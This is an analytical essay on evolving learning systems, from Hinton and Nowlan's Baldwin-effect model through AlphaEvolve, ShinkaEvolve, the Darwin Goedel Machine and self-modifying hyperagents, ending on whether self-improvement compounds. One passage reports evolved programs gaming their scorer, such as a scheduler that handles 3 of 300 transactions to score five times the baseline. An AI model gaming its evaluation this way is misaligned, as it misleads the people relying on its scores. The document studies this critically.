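Natural selection produced a brain that can learn language and arithmetic, not one that already knows them. The comparison with nature therefore leaves open how much of a machine's ability should be evolved rather than learned. The genome could fix everything, so that the candidate never learns, as in the CAM-Brain modules, or it could describe only a learner, which gets its knowledge from experience.

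Evolving a learner takes two loops. In the outer loop, an evolutionary algorithm varies and selects candidates across generations. In the inner loop, each candidate learns during its lifetime, usually by gradient descent, and its performance after learning becomes its fitness score.

### The price of a lifetime

Every candidate has to learn before the outer loop can score it, so the costs of the two loops multiply:

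total cost = number of candidates × cost of one lifetime of learning

For example, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, tested 20,000 neural networks on 450 graphics processors in about seven days. That is about 75,600 processor-hours, or 3.8 per network. If a more capable kind of candidate needed 10,000 times as much training, training one would take about three and a half days on all 450 processors. That is a small training run by current standards, but testing 20,000 candidates would take about 192 years.

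Researchers usually respond by shortening the lifetimes. In the 2018 search, small versions of the networks trained for 25 passes through the data, and only the best few went on to 600 passes at a larger size. This works only if the candidates that perform best early also perform best later. A search that scored animals at age one would probably reject humans, who mature slowly.

### Learning as a guide to evolution

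Learning increases the computation each candidate needs, but it can also reduce the number of candidates that evolution needs. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* with a deliberately extreme model. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene, and only one arrangement of connections is useful. A gene value of 1 makes the connection, 0 omits it, and ? lets the organism switch it on or off itself.

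Without the ? genes, this is the all-or-nothing string again, with 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements.

An organism with open (?) genes tries random switch settings for them and keeps the useful arrangement if it finds it. It can never succeed if any of its fixed genes is wrong. If its fixed genes are all correct and Q genes are open, each trial has a 1/2^Q chance of success. The simulation gave each of 1,000 organisms 1,000 trials per generation. At the start, half the genes were open, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0.

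Organisms that learn sooner leave more offspring. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) gives the fitness in this model as 20 − 19g/1,000 for an organism that succeeds on trial g, and 1 for an organism that never succeeds. This implies the following averages for organisms with no wrong genes.

| Open genes | Chance of success per trial | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | already correct | 20 |
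| 2 | 1 in 4 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |

Without learning, fitness jumps from 1 to 20 at a single point. Learning turns this isolated peak into a slope, because every open gene that changes to the right value doubles the chance of success per trial. Organisms don't pass on what they learn through their genes, but the right genes still spread because their carriers learn faster. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after J. M. Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

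In the first generation, only about three organisms in 1,000 have no wrong gene, and most of those have too many open switches to learn the useful arrangement. On average, one organism in about 1,800 learns it, which is still nearly 600 times the rate at which random genomes without open genes would contain it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, leaving about 55% of the genes right and 45% open.

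According to Hinton and Nowlan, some genes stay open because a few trials are enough to learn the last few settings, so fixing them brings little benefit. The table supports this for up to about five open genes. But the 45% that stayed open is nine of the 20 genes, and an organism with nine open genes still has a fitness about 40% below the maximum, so something else, such as the chance loss of right genes, probably contributes.

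Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms make 20,000 organisms, about 2% of the number of possible arrangements, but those organisms can use up to 20 million learning trials, about 20 times the number of arrangements. Using many trials in place of more organisms suits animals, because a trial takes much less time and energy than growing a new organism. If a computer takes as long to test a switch setting as to test a genome, it would do better to try every arrangement in turn.

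An engineer therefore benefits only if the inner loop searches better than random guessing. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that the model's organisms search at random and do not learn in the proper sense. Hinton and Nowlan expected better learning procedures to strengthen the effect, and gradient descent is far better than random search wherever there is a slope to follow. They also noted that an organism must be able to recognise when it has found the useful arrangement. For general intelligence, this means the engineer, or earlier evolution, has to give the learner a signal of when it is improving.

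### Networks that evolve and then train

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) used evolution to choose the layout of a neural network and gradient descent to set the connection strengths. The task, CIFAR-10, was to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. All 1,000 networks in the first population had a single layer and performed very badly.

About 250 computers worked on the population at once. Each repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the worse one, and made a mutated copy of the better one. It then trained the copy and scored it on 5,000 photographs not used in training. Mutations could insert or remove a layer, add a shortcut between layers, or change a layer's size. The researchers chose these mutations to resemble changes a human designer might try.

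| Source of the network | Correct on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Same mutations, with parents chosen at random | 87.3% |
| Evolution, with every network trained from scratch | 92.2% |
| ResNet, designed by people | 93.4% |
| Evolution, average of five runs | 94.1% |
| Evolution, best run | 94.6% |
| Wide ResNet, designed by people | 96.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adjustments by people | 96.4% |
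| DenseNet, designed by people | 96.7% |

Evolution began from a very poor starting point and produced networks that performed within the range of recent human designs. The mutations could in principle have produced the Wide ResNet in the table, but no run found anything as good. The populations settled at local optima, and smaller populations settled at worse ones.

Each run took about 9 × 10¹⁹ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP). The random control ran on the same hardware for the same time but used only 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its networks were small and trained quickly, so it spent most of its time setting them up. The result shows that selection mattered, but not how the two methods would compare at equal computation.

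Most children also inherited their parent's trained connection strengths wherever the layers still matched, so training continued across generations. The 92.2% in the table comes from a run without this inheritance.

Real and colleagues compared methods more carefully in their 2018 search. They ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run and the same code for training and testing. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a second neural network proposed the designs and received a reward for accurate ones. Evolution improved fastest at the beginning. By the end, evolution and reinforcement learning had produced about equally accurate networks, and both were ahead of random search. The evolved networks also needed less computation to run than those from reinforcement learning.

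The group named its best network AmoebaNet-A. An enlarged version set a record by correctly classifying 83.9% of the photographs on ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 classes. The group described it as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs.

People supplied much more of this design than they had in 2017. The search used a framework from earlier work, in which a network is a fixed stack of repeated modules. For each of two kinds of module, evolution chose only five pairs of operations and how to connect them. The operations came from a short list that experts already knew to be useful, and the networks still learned entirely by gradient descent. The experiment is good evidence that evolution can refine a learner, but it didn't test whether evolution can invent one.

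### Evolving the learning algorithm

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used evolution to search for programs that could learn. Each program had three parts: Setup prepared its memory, Predict took an example and produced an answer, and Learn received the correct answer and could change the memory. The programs used up to 65 basic operations, such as adding numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers kept to mathematics that people usually learn by the end of high school and deliberately left out derivatives.

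Random search found one acceptable program in 10 million, even when fitting a straight-line relationship using only the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient on this task, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the backward calculation of the slopes that gradient descent uses. The training data came from "teacher" networks with two layers and random connection strengths. When the search used a single teacher, the winning program just contained that teacher's connection strengths. When it used many teachers, no fixed set could fit them all, and evolution produced a program that learned the strengths by backpropagation.

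Evolving a learner requires problems that differ from one lifetime to the next. If every lifetime presents the same problem, evolution can store the answer in the genome, and learning brings no advantage.

However, the researchers had made this discovery much easier by selecting the pieces from which evolution assembled backpropagation. For this experiment, they allowed only the operations that two-layer networks use. One of these was a step function, which is exactly the slope of the simple artificial neurons in the teacher networks. They also fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution.

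A separate experiment removed these restrictions and started from empty programs. The programs had to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, each reduced to 8 to 256 numbers. Such small inputs kept each program's lifetime short, so a processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, 10,000 processes running for five days would get through 9 to 43 trillion programs, including duplicates that the system recognised and skipped.

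The resulting programs beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 runs. In a final test on full-sized photographs, the best program scored 84.06%, against 82.22% for the two-layer network. The best program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, adjusted the size of its learning steps and combined connection strengths from different stages of training. Researchers already knew all these techniques, but none was in the instruction set.

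Evolution also adapted the learning algorithm to its circumstances. When Real and colleagues started from a working network and allowed little time for training, programs that gradually reduced the size of their learning steps evolved in all 30 runs. With ten times as many passes through the data, such programs evolved in only 3 of 30 runs.

The two-layer network was a low standard even in 2020. The programs had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each further layer separately. The programs also could not express convolution, the technique behind most successful image classifiers. People had divided the program into predicting and learning, and had written the procedure that presented the examples. After evolution finished, the researchers had to retune the program's constants for new tasks, and they corrected some lines of code by hand.

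A recent successor, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), replaces blind mutation with edits by a language model. It evolves optimisers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. A neural network in each optimiser learns to control the search. The system picks an earlier version from a family tree, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and the language model edits its code. The system then trains the new version briefly before scoring it, so each candidate still learns during its lifetime.

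Yu and colleagues report that after 100 such steps from a deliberately naive template, the best optimisers beat recent human-made ones on three kinds of problem. AutoML-Zero needed trillions of candidates, although it had a different task and started from much less. Yu and colleagues' template already included a learning network, an optimiser and a training procedure, and the LLM had learned from human code, although their title describes this as evolving an optimiser "from zero".

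### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed extending this kind of automation to everything general intelligence requires. His programme has three pillars: searching for network architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which agents learn. Image classifiers like AmoebaNet belong to the first and AutoML-Zero to the second. POET was an early step towards the third, which Clune considered the hardest and least understood. He defined the programme by how much it automates, so the outer loop does not have to be evolutionary.

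Clune's main argument is historical. Researchers in computer vision first tried to program sight by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computation for the algorithm to learn the whole system, which worked better. Clune saw the same shift from hand design to learning beginning in network architectures and learning algorithms, and expected it to continue.

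He also thought building a general intelligence by hand was harder than most researchers admitted. He listed more than fifty components it might need, from memory and attention to planning and causal reasoning, and assumed many more were undiscovered. Someone would then have to combine them, and a component that works well with some may fail with others. The most ambitious systems he knew of had combined around six to thirteen components. He doubted small teams publishing a few papers a year could complete this work.

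Clune's last reason was that natural evolution had already produced general intelligence, so this is the only approach "that we are certain can work". He concluded that it would probably succeed before hand design, though either could come first.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because learning replaced hand-made edge detectors but people still wrote the learning algorithm. The success of learned vision is therefore also a success for a hand-written algorithm. The difficulty of combining components affects an automated search too, since it has to test the combinations and run a lifetime of learning for each one. Evolution's success also does not show that the method can work with a feasible amount of computation. Clune conceded that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and left open how to manage with less.

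### Is the genome more like source code?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes argued that people who compare training a neural network to evolution had matched up the wrong parts, and he proposed a different way to match them.

| Human intelligence | Machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers write for the learning algorithm |
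| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained system's behaviour |

Evolution does not appear in this table because engineers take its place by writing the code. Byrnes objected to the idea that an outer loop would be the "lead designer" and produce a learning algorithm whose principles its builders did not know. He did not object to automated searches that adjust the number of layers or the learning rate in an algorithm that people designed and understand.

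His central argument was that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run, so that a computer can test millions of them, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it runs in a fraction of a second and has to handle the variety of the visible world. A learning algorithm meets neither, since it may run for weeks on a supercomputer and works by a few general principles, such as expecting to see again what it has seen before.

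The experiments fit the first part of this argument. AutoML-Zero could test trillions of learning algorithms only because it gave each one a tiny task. The searches for image classifiers, which trained each candidate for longer, relied far more on human designs.

Byrnes also pointed out that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm directly, just as they had invented aircraft. AutoML-Zero had already evolved whole learning algorithms when he wrote this, but its programs fell short of the best results of their time, and he allowed for such exceptions. His other example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that acquired a great deal of common-sense knowledge from a simple, human-designed learning algorithm. GPT-3 also counts against Clune's expectation that hand design would require combining dozens of separate components.

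One objection is that if the learning algorithm is so simple, evolution should not have needed billions of years to find it. Byrnes replied that a good learning algorithm also needs a suitable reward, a large enough brain and a culture full of ideas to learn from. For early humans, absorbing ideas and sharing them were each of little use without the other, but engineers can give a machine ideas that people have already written down.

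Hannun made some of the best arguments for the other side. Evolution took nearly four billion years, about a billion times as long as the few years an individual spends learning. He inferred that evolution should probably get a larger share of the computing budget than it does, even though its search was much less efficient than learning. He also observed that researchers often cannot explain why one network architecture works better than another, which suggests that they do not understand their own learning algorithms as well as Byrnes implied.

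The comparison of durations is a poor guide to what engineers need, because much of evolution's time went into cells, bodies and immune systems, and engineers can skip whatever they already know how to build. Hannun's observation about architectures is a stronger argument, but it mostly supports the limited searches that Byrnes accepted.

The weakest point in Byrnes's case is his claim that learning algorithms are simple. His own example of a state-of-the-art system, the game-playing program AlphaStar, had a learning algorithm he called "rather complicated", with at least half a dozen parts. The human genome's 0.75 gigabytes could encode a very complicated learner. Even a simple learner could be hard to find, like the useful arrangement of 20 connections in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

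### Evidence that could decide between them

Clune and Byrnes disagree about whether automated search or people will produce the best learning algorithms. If Clune is right, an automated search should eventually produce a learning algorithm that works on principles its builders did not give it and beats the best human designs. The comparison would have to count the computation used by the search and use training runs as large as those of the leading systems. Byrnes is right if people keep inventing the best learning algorithms and automated searches only adjust them.

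The length of the lifetimes also matters. Suppose an evolved algorithm beats a human design by five points after an hour of training. If it keeps that lead after a thousand hours, researchers can save compute by searching with short lifetimes and then use the result at full scale. If the lead disappears, they have to run long lifetimes in the outer loop. The compute for each long lifetime is then multiplied by the number of lifetimes, so Byrnes's approach needs much less compute.

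Another test is to remove human contributions one at a time. Researchers could repeat the backpropagation experiment with all 65 operations and no fixed program lengths, and then without the division into Predict and Learn. If the computation needed rises modestly at each stage, evolution could plausibly do most of the designing. If it rises a millionfold, the original success depended mostly on the researchers' choices.

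Systems like that of Yu and colleagues are harder to classify. They automate the design of a learner, as Clune hoped. But an LLM that reads test results, forms an idea and rewrites the code is following what Byrnes called "the usual engineering approach", even though no person writes the code. A control experiment could measure how much the evolutionary part contributes by having the same LLM edit versions picked at random. When Real and colleagues removed selection in this way in 2017, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.3%, but their mutations were random, and accuracy might fall much less with an LLM that understands the code.

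## Language models as the source of variation

Random mutation breaks most of the programs it changes, whereas an LLM trained on human code can propose edits that fit the existing program. In recent years, researchers have replaced random mutation with LLMs and kept the rest of the evolutionary algorithm. An automatic test still scores each new program, and the better programs are more likely to become parents.

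*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) used an LLM to mutate programs that generated simulated walking robots. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, used this method to find new mathematical constructions. It evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and drew millions of samples from fairly small models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which edits whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

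### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps.

1. It draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration. The database keeps good programs of different kinds, as MAP-Elites does, and borrows from methods that divide the population into separate "islands".
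2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores, and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. An LLM replies with an edit, which consists of a passage of existing code and the new code to put in its place. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluation function. It can start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them, which saves time on the harder ones.
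5. It adds promising new programs and their scores to the database.

In an example from the white paper, the parent is an image classifier with three blocks of layers and an accuracy of 86.2%. The LLM suggests adding a fourth block. Because a bigger network may fit its training data too closely, the LLM also suggests a training method that discourages large connection strengths. A random mutation might have added the block, but would rarely have changed the training method to suit. This is close to what Turing wanted from his experimenter, who could trace a weakness to its cause and think of a mutation to correct it.

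### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49.

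The saving grows each time a program splits large matrices into smaller blocks. Matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 allow six levels of 4 × 4 splitting, so the new method needs (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, of the multiplications that Strassen's needs.

Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Commentators disputed the claim, because Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications. It uses the identity:

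a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two products of the form (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), which makes 32. The products a₁a₂ depend only on the rows of the first matrix and the products b₁b₂ only on the columns of the second, so each set adds eight, for a total of 48. But the identity assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂. This is true of numbers and generally false of matrices, so Winograd's method fails when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. A footnote in the white paper acknowledges that methods of this kind exist and can't work recursively. Google's claim therefore holds for recursive methods, which are the ones that speed up the multiplication of large matrices. (An earlier system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.)

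AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that uses gradient descent to search for multiplication methods, and evolved that program rather than the method itself. Over 15 mutations, the LLM changed the optimiser, added random noise, and introduced a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole or half values.

The group also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. The constructions are public, so anyone can check these results.

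### Results inside Google

The results from Google's own computers are harder to check from outside. One of them is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If the job would take half of each on one machine, the score is −3. If it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory on another, the score is −5.25. The rule favors the first machine because the job would leave the second with too little processor capacity for most other jobs to use its remaining memory.

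This rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, by the company's own measurements. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it. An LLM usually writes code that people can follow, whereas de Garis expected evolved systems to be black boxes.

Novikov and colleagues also reported that AlphaEvolve made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company post from May, listed many more applications.

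| Field | Google DeepMind's claim |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Electricity grids | A neural network found workable power flows in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Quantum computing | Circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs |
| Databases | 20% less unnecessary writing to storage |
| Deliveries by FM Logistic | Routes 10.4% more efficient than the previous solutions |
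| A large model at Klarna | Training twice as fast |

These claims all come from the company, some of them supported by quotations from customers, and the post does not describe how the comparisons were made. It also quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a "counterintuitive" circuit that AlphaEvolve designed for the company's next AI chips. The only chip improvement in the 2025 white paper removed some unnecessary bits, which the paper says ordinary design software had also caught.

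### Fewer samples and cheaper models

Each sample costs money, so later systems try to use fewer. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) reported that their system, ShinkaEvolve, beat AlphaEvolve's solution to a packing problem with only 150 samples, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. The problem is to fit 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve also ran for 75 generations to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions, and for 50 generations to improve programs that already did well in coding contests.

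ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, reduces the number of samples it needs mainly by choosing more carefully which programs become parents and which new programs to test. One of its rules multiplies a program's score-based weight by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring it already has. A program with four offspring is therefore a fifth as likely to become a parent as an equally good program with none. When a new program closely resembles an existing one, the system asks an LLM whether the difference is meaningful before testing it. It also shifts work towards the LLMs that have recently produced the largest improvements.

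Some of this efficiency came from human knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the packing problem gave the best known total and hints such as placing circles at the corners and edges. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the system three times with this prompt, and it matched its published result every time. With a prompt that contained almost no hints, it matched the result in one of three runs. The count of 150 samples does not include any work that went into discovering the hints.

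Another way to save money is to divide the work between cheap and expensive models. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which cheap LLMs write most of the programs and a leading model steps in at fixed intervals. If the search is progressing, the leading model combines ideas from several good programs. If progress has slowed, it repairs the best program, and if progress has nearly stopped, it proposes an entirely different approach. Ha and colleagues tested the system on 176 tasks and reported that it equalled or beat methods that use a leading model throughout, at up to 80% lower cost.

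### Agents that rewrite themselves

Whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves the coding agent that makes the changes. It starts with one agent, which consists of an LLM and the surrounding code that lets it read files, run commands and edit software. The agent rewrites this surrounding code, and the system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive. Later rounds can start from any working agent in the archive, not just the current best. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, but it relies on tests where that machine would need a proof that a change to its own code was beneficial.

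The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. SWE-bench has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the version that people had screened for quality. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

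These flaws make the 50% a poor measure of how well the final agent can program. They affect the comparison between the first and last agents less, because both used the same LLM and faced the same tests, but some of the gain could have come from getting the LLM to reproduce solutions it had seen before.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change one of its parts, a procedure written by people that analyzes the test results and determines what the agent should improve. The design relies on self-repair being a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the coding tests also gets better at repairing its own code. An agent learning to write poetry would not get better at self-repair in this way.

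In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced self-improving programs called hyperagents. Each is a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes, and it can edit either. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They did much better than earlier self-improving systems at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing rewards for simulated robots. Some hyperagents gave themselves a permanent memory and a way to track their own performance.

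The group then moved hyperagents from these two tasks to a new one, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. These hyperagents produced better markers than an unevolved hyperagent would have, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes. This is good evidence that the system had learned something general about improving programs. In further tests, progress nearly disappeared when the group either stopped hyperagents from modifying themselves or removed the archive.

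*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several systems related to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by the success of its descendants, since an agent that performs well may still be bad at producing improved versions. Live-SWE-Agent extends its own tools while working on a problem, rather than between generations.

In some of these systems, variation comes from an agent that can inspect a whole project rather than from a single edit. Yu and colleagues' system for designing optimisers uses two such agents. The first reads the results of earlier attempts and rewrites both agents' instructions. The second then edits the optimiser's code, training procedure and neural network together, which makes a round more like a short engineering project than a mutation.

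### How much credit evolution deserves

Someone could also ask an LLM for thousands of separate solutions and keep the best one, so the benefit of evolution is only what it adds beyond this.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the LLM the same starting program every time. This version did worse on both the matrix and the sphere problems, averaged over three runs. Removing the background information from the prompts also hurt results on both, and using only a small LLM hurt the matrix search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) made a similar comparison with programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each method could make 64 proposals per run. The evolving populations kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts.

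Giving each method the same number of proposals favours evolution, because its prompts contain earlier programs and so cost more to process. Gideoni and colleagues instead gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One asked the LLM for each program independently. The other showed it a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of score.

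The independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results may be due to luck. On the sphere problem, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help.

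The same group re-examined the evolved procedures for answering competition mathematics questions. After ten evaluations instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's procedure was no better than the best of a set of independent samples. Both did worse than asking the LLM several times and taking the most common answer.

Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) made the most careful comparison by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000.

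| Task | Cost of an evolutionary proposal, in independent samples | Evolution's lead at equal tokens, across three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible (Heilbronn problem) | 6.0 | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 4.6 | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 | 2% to 4% |
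| Running LLMs efficiently on shared hardware | 4.8 | about 0% |

Evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. Oved and colleagues attributed the exception to the Heilbronn problem itself, where a good program can keep improving for a long time. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as improving an existing program.

The comparison may underestimate evolution over longer runs. It ended when the independent samples ran out, so it used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most of the tasks, while evolution was still improving. A small lead can also be valuable, since 0.7% of Google's computers is a large number of machines.

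Selection also made programs that exploited the scoring more common. On the transaction task, one program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scoring program accepted this. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used the same trick. With one of the systems, evolution appeared to be five times as good as sampling for the same number of tokens, but its lead fell to 2% after the team disqualified such programs.

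Most published comparisons are less reliable than this one. An earlier paper by Oved, Pony and colleagues, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), found that the system that did worst on the data-transfer task when each system had one run did best when each had forty. Researchers usually report one to three runs. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving recommendation and ranking systems, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

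### Which models make good mutators

The choice of LLM affects the search as well as the quality of individual programs. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 LLMs on eight tasks, such as planning routes and discovering equations, and collected about 72,000 candidates. LLMs that gave better answers without evolution usually achieved better final results with it, but some that started with nearly equal performance ended with very different results.

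The best predictor of success was how often an LLM produced a new best solution, however small the improvement. Successful LLMs made frequent modest gains and gradually narrowed their search to one promising region. Less successful ones kept proposing very different solutions. On average, the novelty of an LLM's proposals did not predict its final score.

To test this, the researchers had a second LLM write some of the offspring. It solved the task directly about as well as the first but was worse at improving existing solutions. The more offspring it wrote, the worse the results became on route planning and packing, though the effect was weaker when the task was to improve a prompt. The second LLM may have differed in other ways, so the test is imperfect. The study also used LLMs from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and current ones may behave differently.

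These findings seem to conflict with the maze experiments, in which novelty search easily beat selection for progress, but the maze's score was deceptive. An LLM can refine a solution only if small improvements lead toward a better one, and the tasks in this study apparently met that condition. If the route to general intelligence is deceptive, an LLM that reliably makes small improvements could get stuck just as the robots did.

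### Extending an existing intelligence

AlphaEvolve requires a score that a computer can calculate. Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that this excludes tasks that need experiments by hand, and concentrated on mathematics and computing, where automatic scores are common. Nobody has such a score for general intelligence. AlphaEvolve can use an LLM to judge qualities that are hard to define, such as whether a program is simple. But the search could then find programs that the LLM rates highly even though they lack the intended quality, and the LLM may not recognise abilities that exceed its own.

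People also decide what to search through, and this can matter more than the search. One of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues studied is to find the lowest possible bound in an inequality. Every method they tried lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521, as AlphaEvolve had. They then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, so the human change lowered the bound by more than ten times as much as the automated search had.

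The more basic limitation is that the variations come from an LLM, which learned to program through gradient descent on human text and code before evolution began. Without the LLM, the method is genetic programming, which took millions of generations to print a short sentence. Removing selection instead leaves repeated sampling from the LLM, which did almost as well on four of the five tasks in the IBM comparison. The success of AlphaEvolve and its successors is therefore evidence that evolution can extend an existing intelligence, but not that variation and selection could produce one from scratch with a feasible amount of computation.

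An engineer could reply that this distinction doesn't matter. Natural selection also built human brains by modifying animals that already worked, and if LLMs are a good starting point, there is no reason to start from random code. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means giving up the original ambition of evolutionary engineering, because most of the intelligence then comes from training on human writing and evolution only has to supply the rest.

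### Could the improvements compound?

That remainder could still be large if each improvement makes the next one easier. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has sped up Gemini's training. A better Gemini might improve AlphaEvolve, which could then find larger savings. Hyperagents extend this idea to the procedure that proposes the changes.

Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Suppose the first round improves a system by an amount g, and each later round brings k times the gain of the round before. The total after many rounds approaches:

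g × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = g / (1 − k), if k is less than 1

With a first gain of 1%, endless rounds add up to 2% if k is 0.5 and 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1.1, twenty rounds add up to about 57% and fifty to more than 1,100%. Showing that a system has improved itself once, or even ten times, is therefore weak evidence that its improvement will accelerate. Researchers would have to measure whether the gains are growing.

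The transfer experiment with hyperagents is the best evidence for compounding. An improvement procedure that had evolved on two tasks worked better on a third, and in another test, gains from one setting continued to build in a new one. A value of k above 1 would require such improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues said, however, that they had not established self-accelerating improvement, because they used fixed tests and a fixed LLM.

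Other evidence suggests that k is usually below 1 within a single search. In the study of 15 LLMs, most new best solutions appeared in the early generations, and the three systems in *Evolution or Illusion?* often gained more from a fresh start than from running longer. Both results are expected when a search uses up the easy improvements to one program, so the pattern may not hold for a system that can also move on to new problems.

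The fixed LLM is probably the most serious obstacle. A hyperagent can give its LLM better instructions, tools and memory, but it can't make the LLM itself more capable, so it will eventually run out of useful changes to the surrounding code. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of its own LLM by 1%, but the researchers did not report that the resulting model was any better at proposing edits. Some groups have started to retrain the LLM during the search, using the scores of its earlier proposals. Novikov and colleagues thought the benefits of such retraining at AlphaEvolve's scale still needed investigation.

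## What it would cost to repeat evolution

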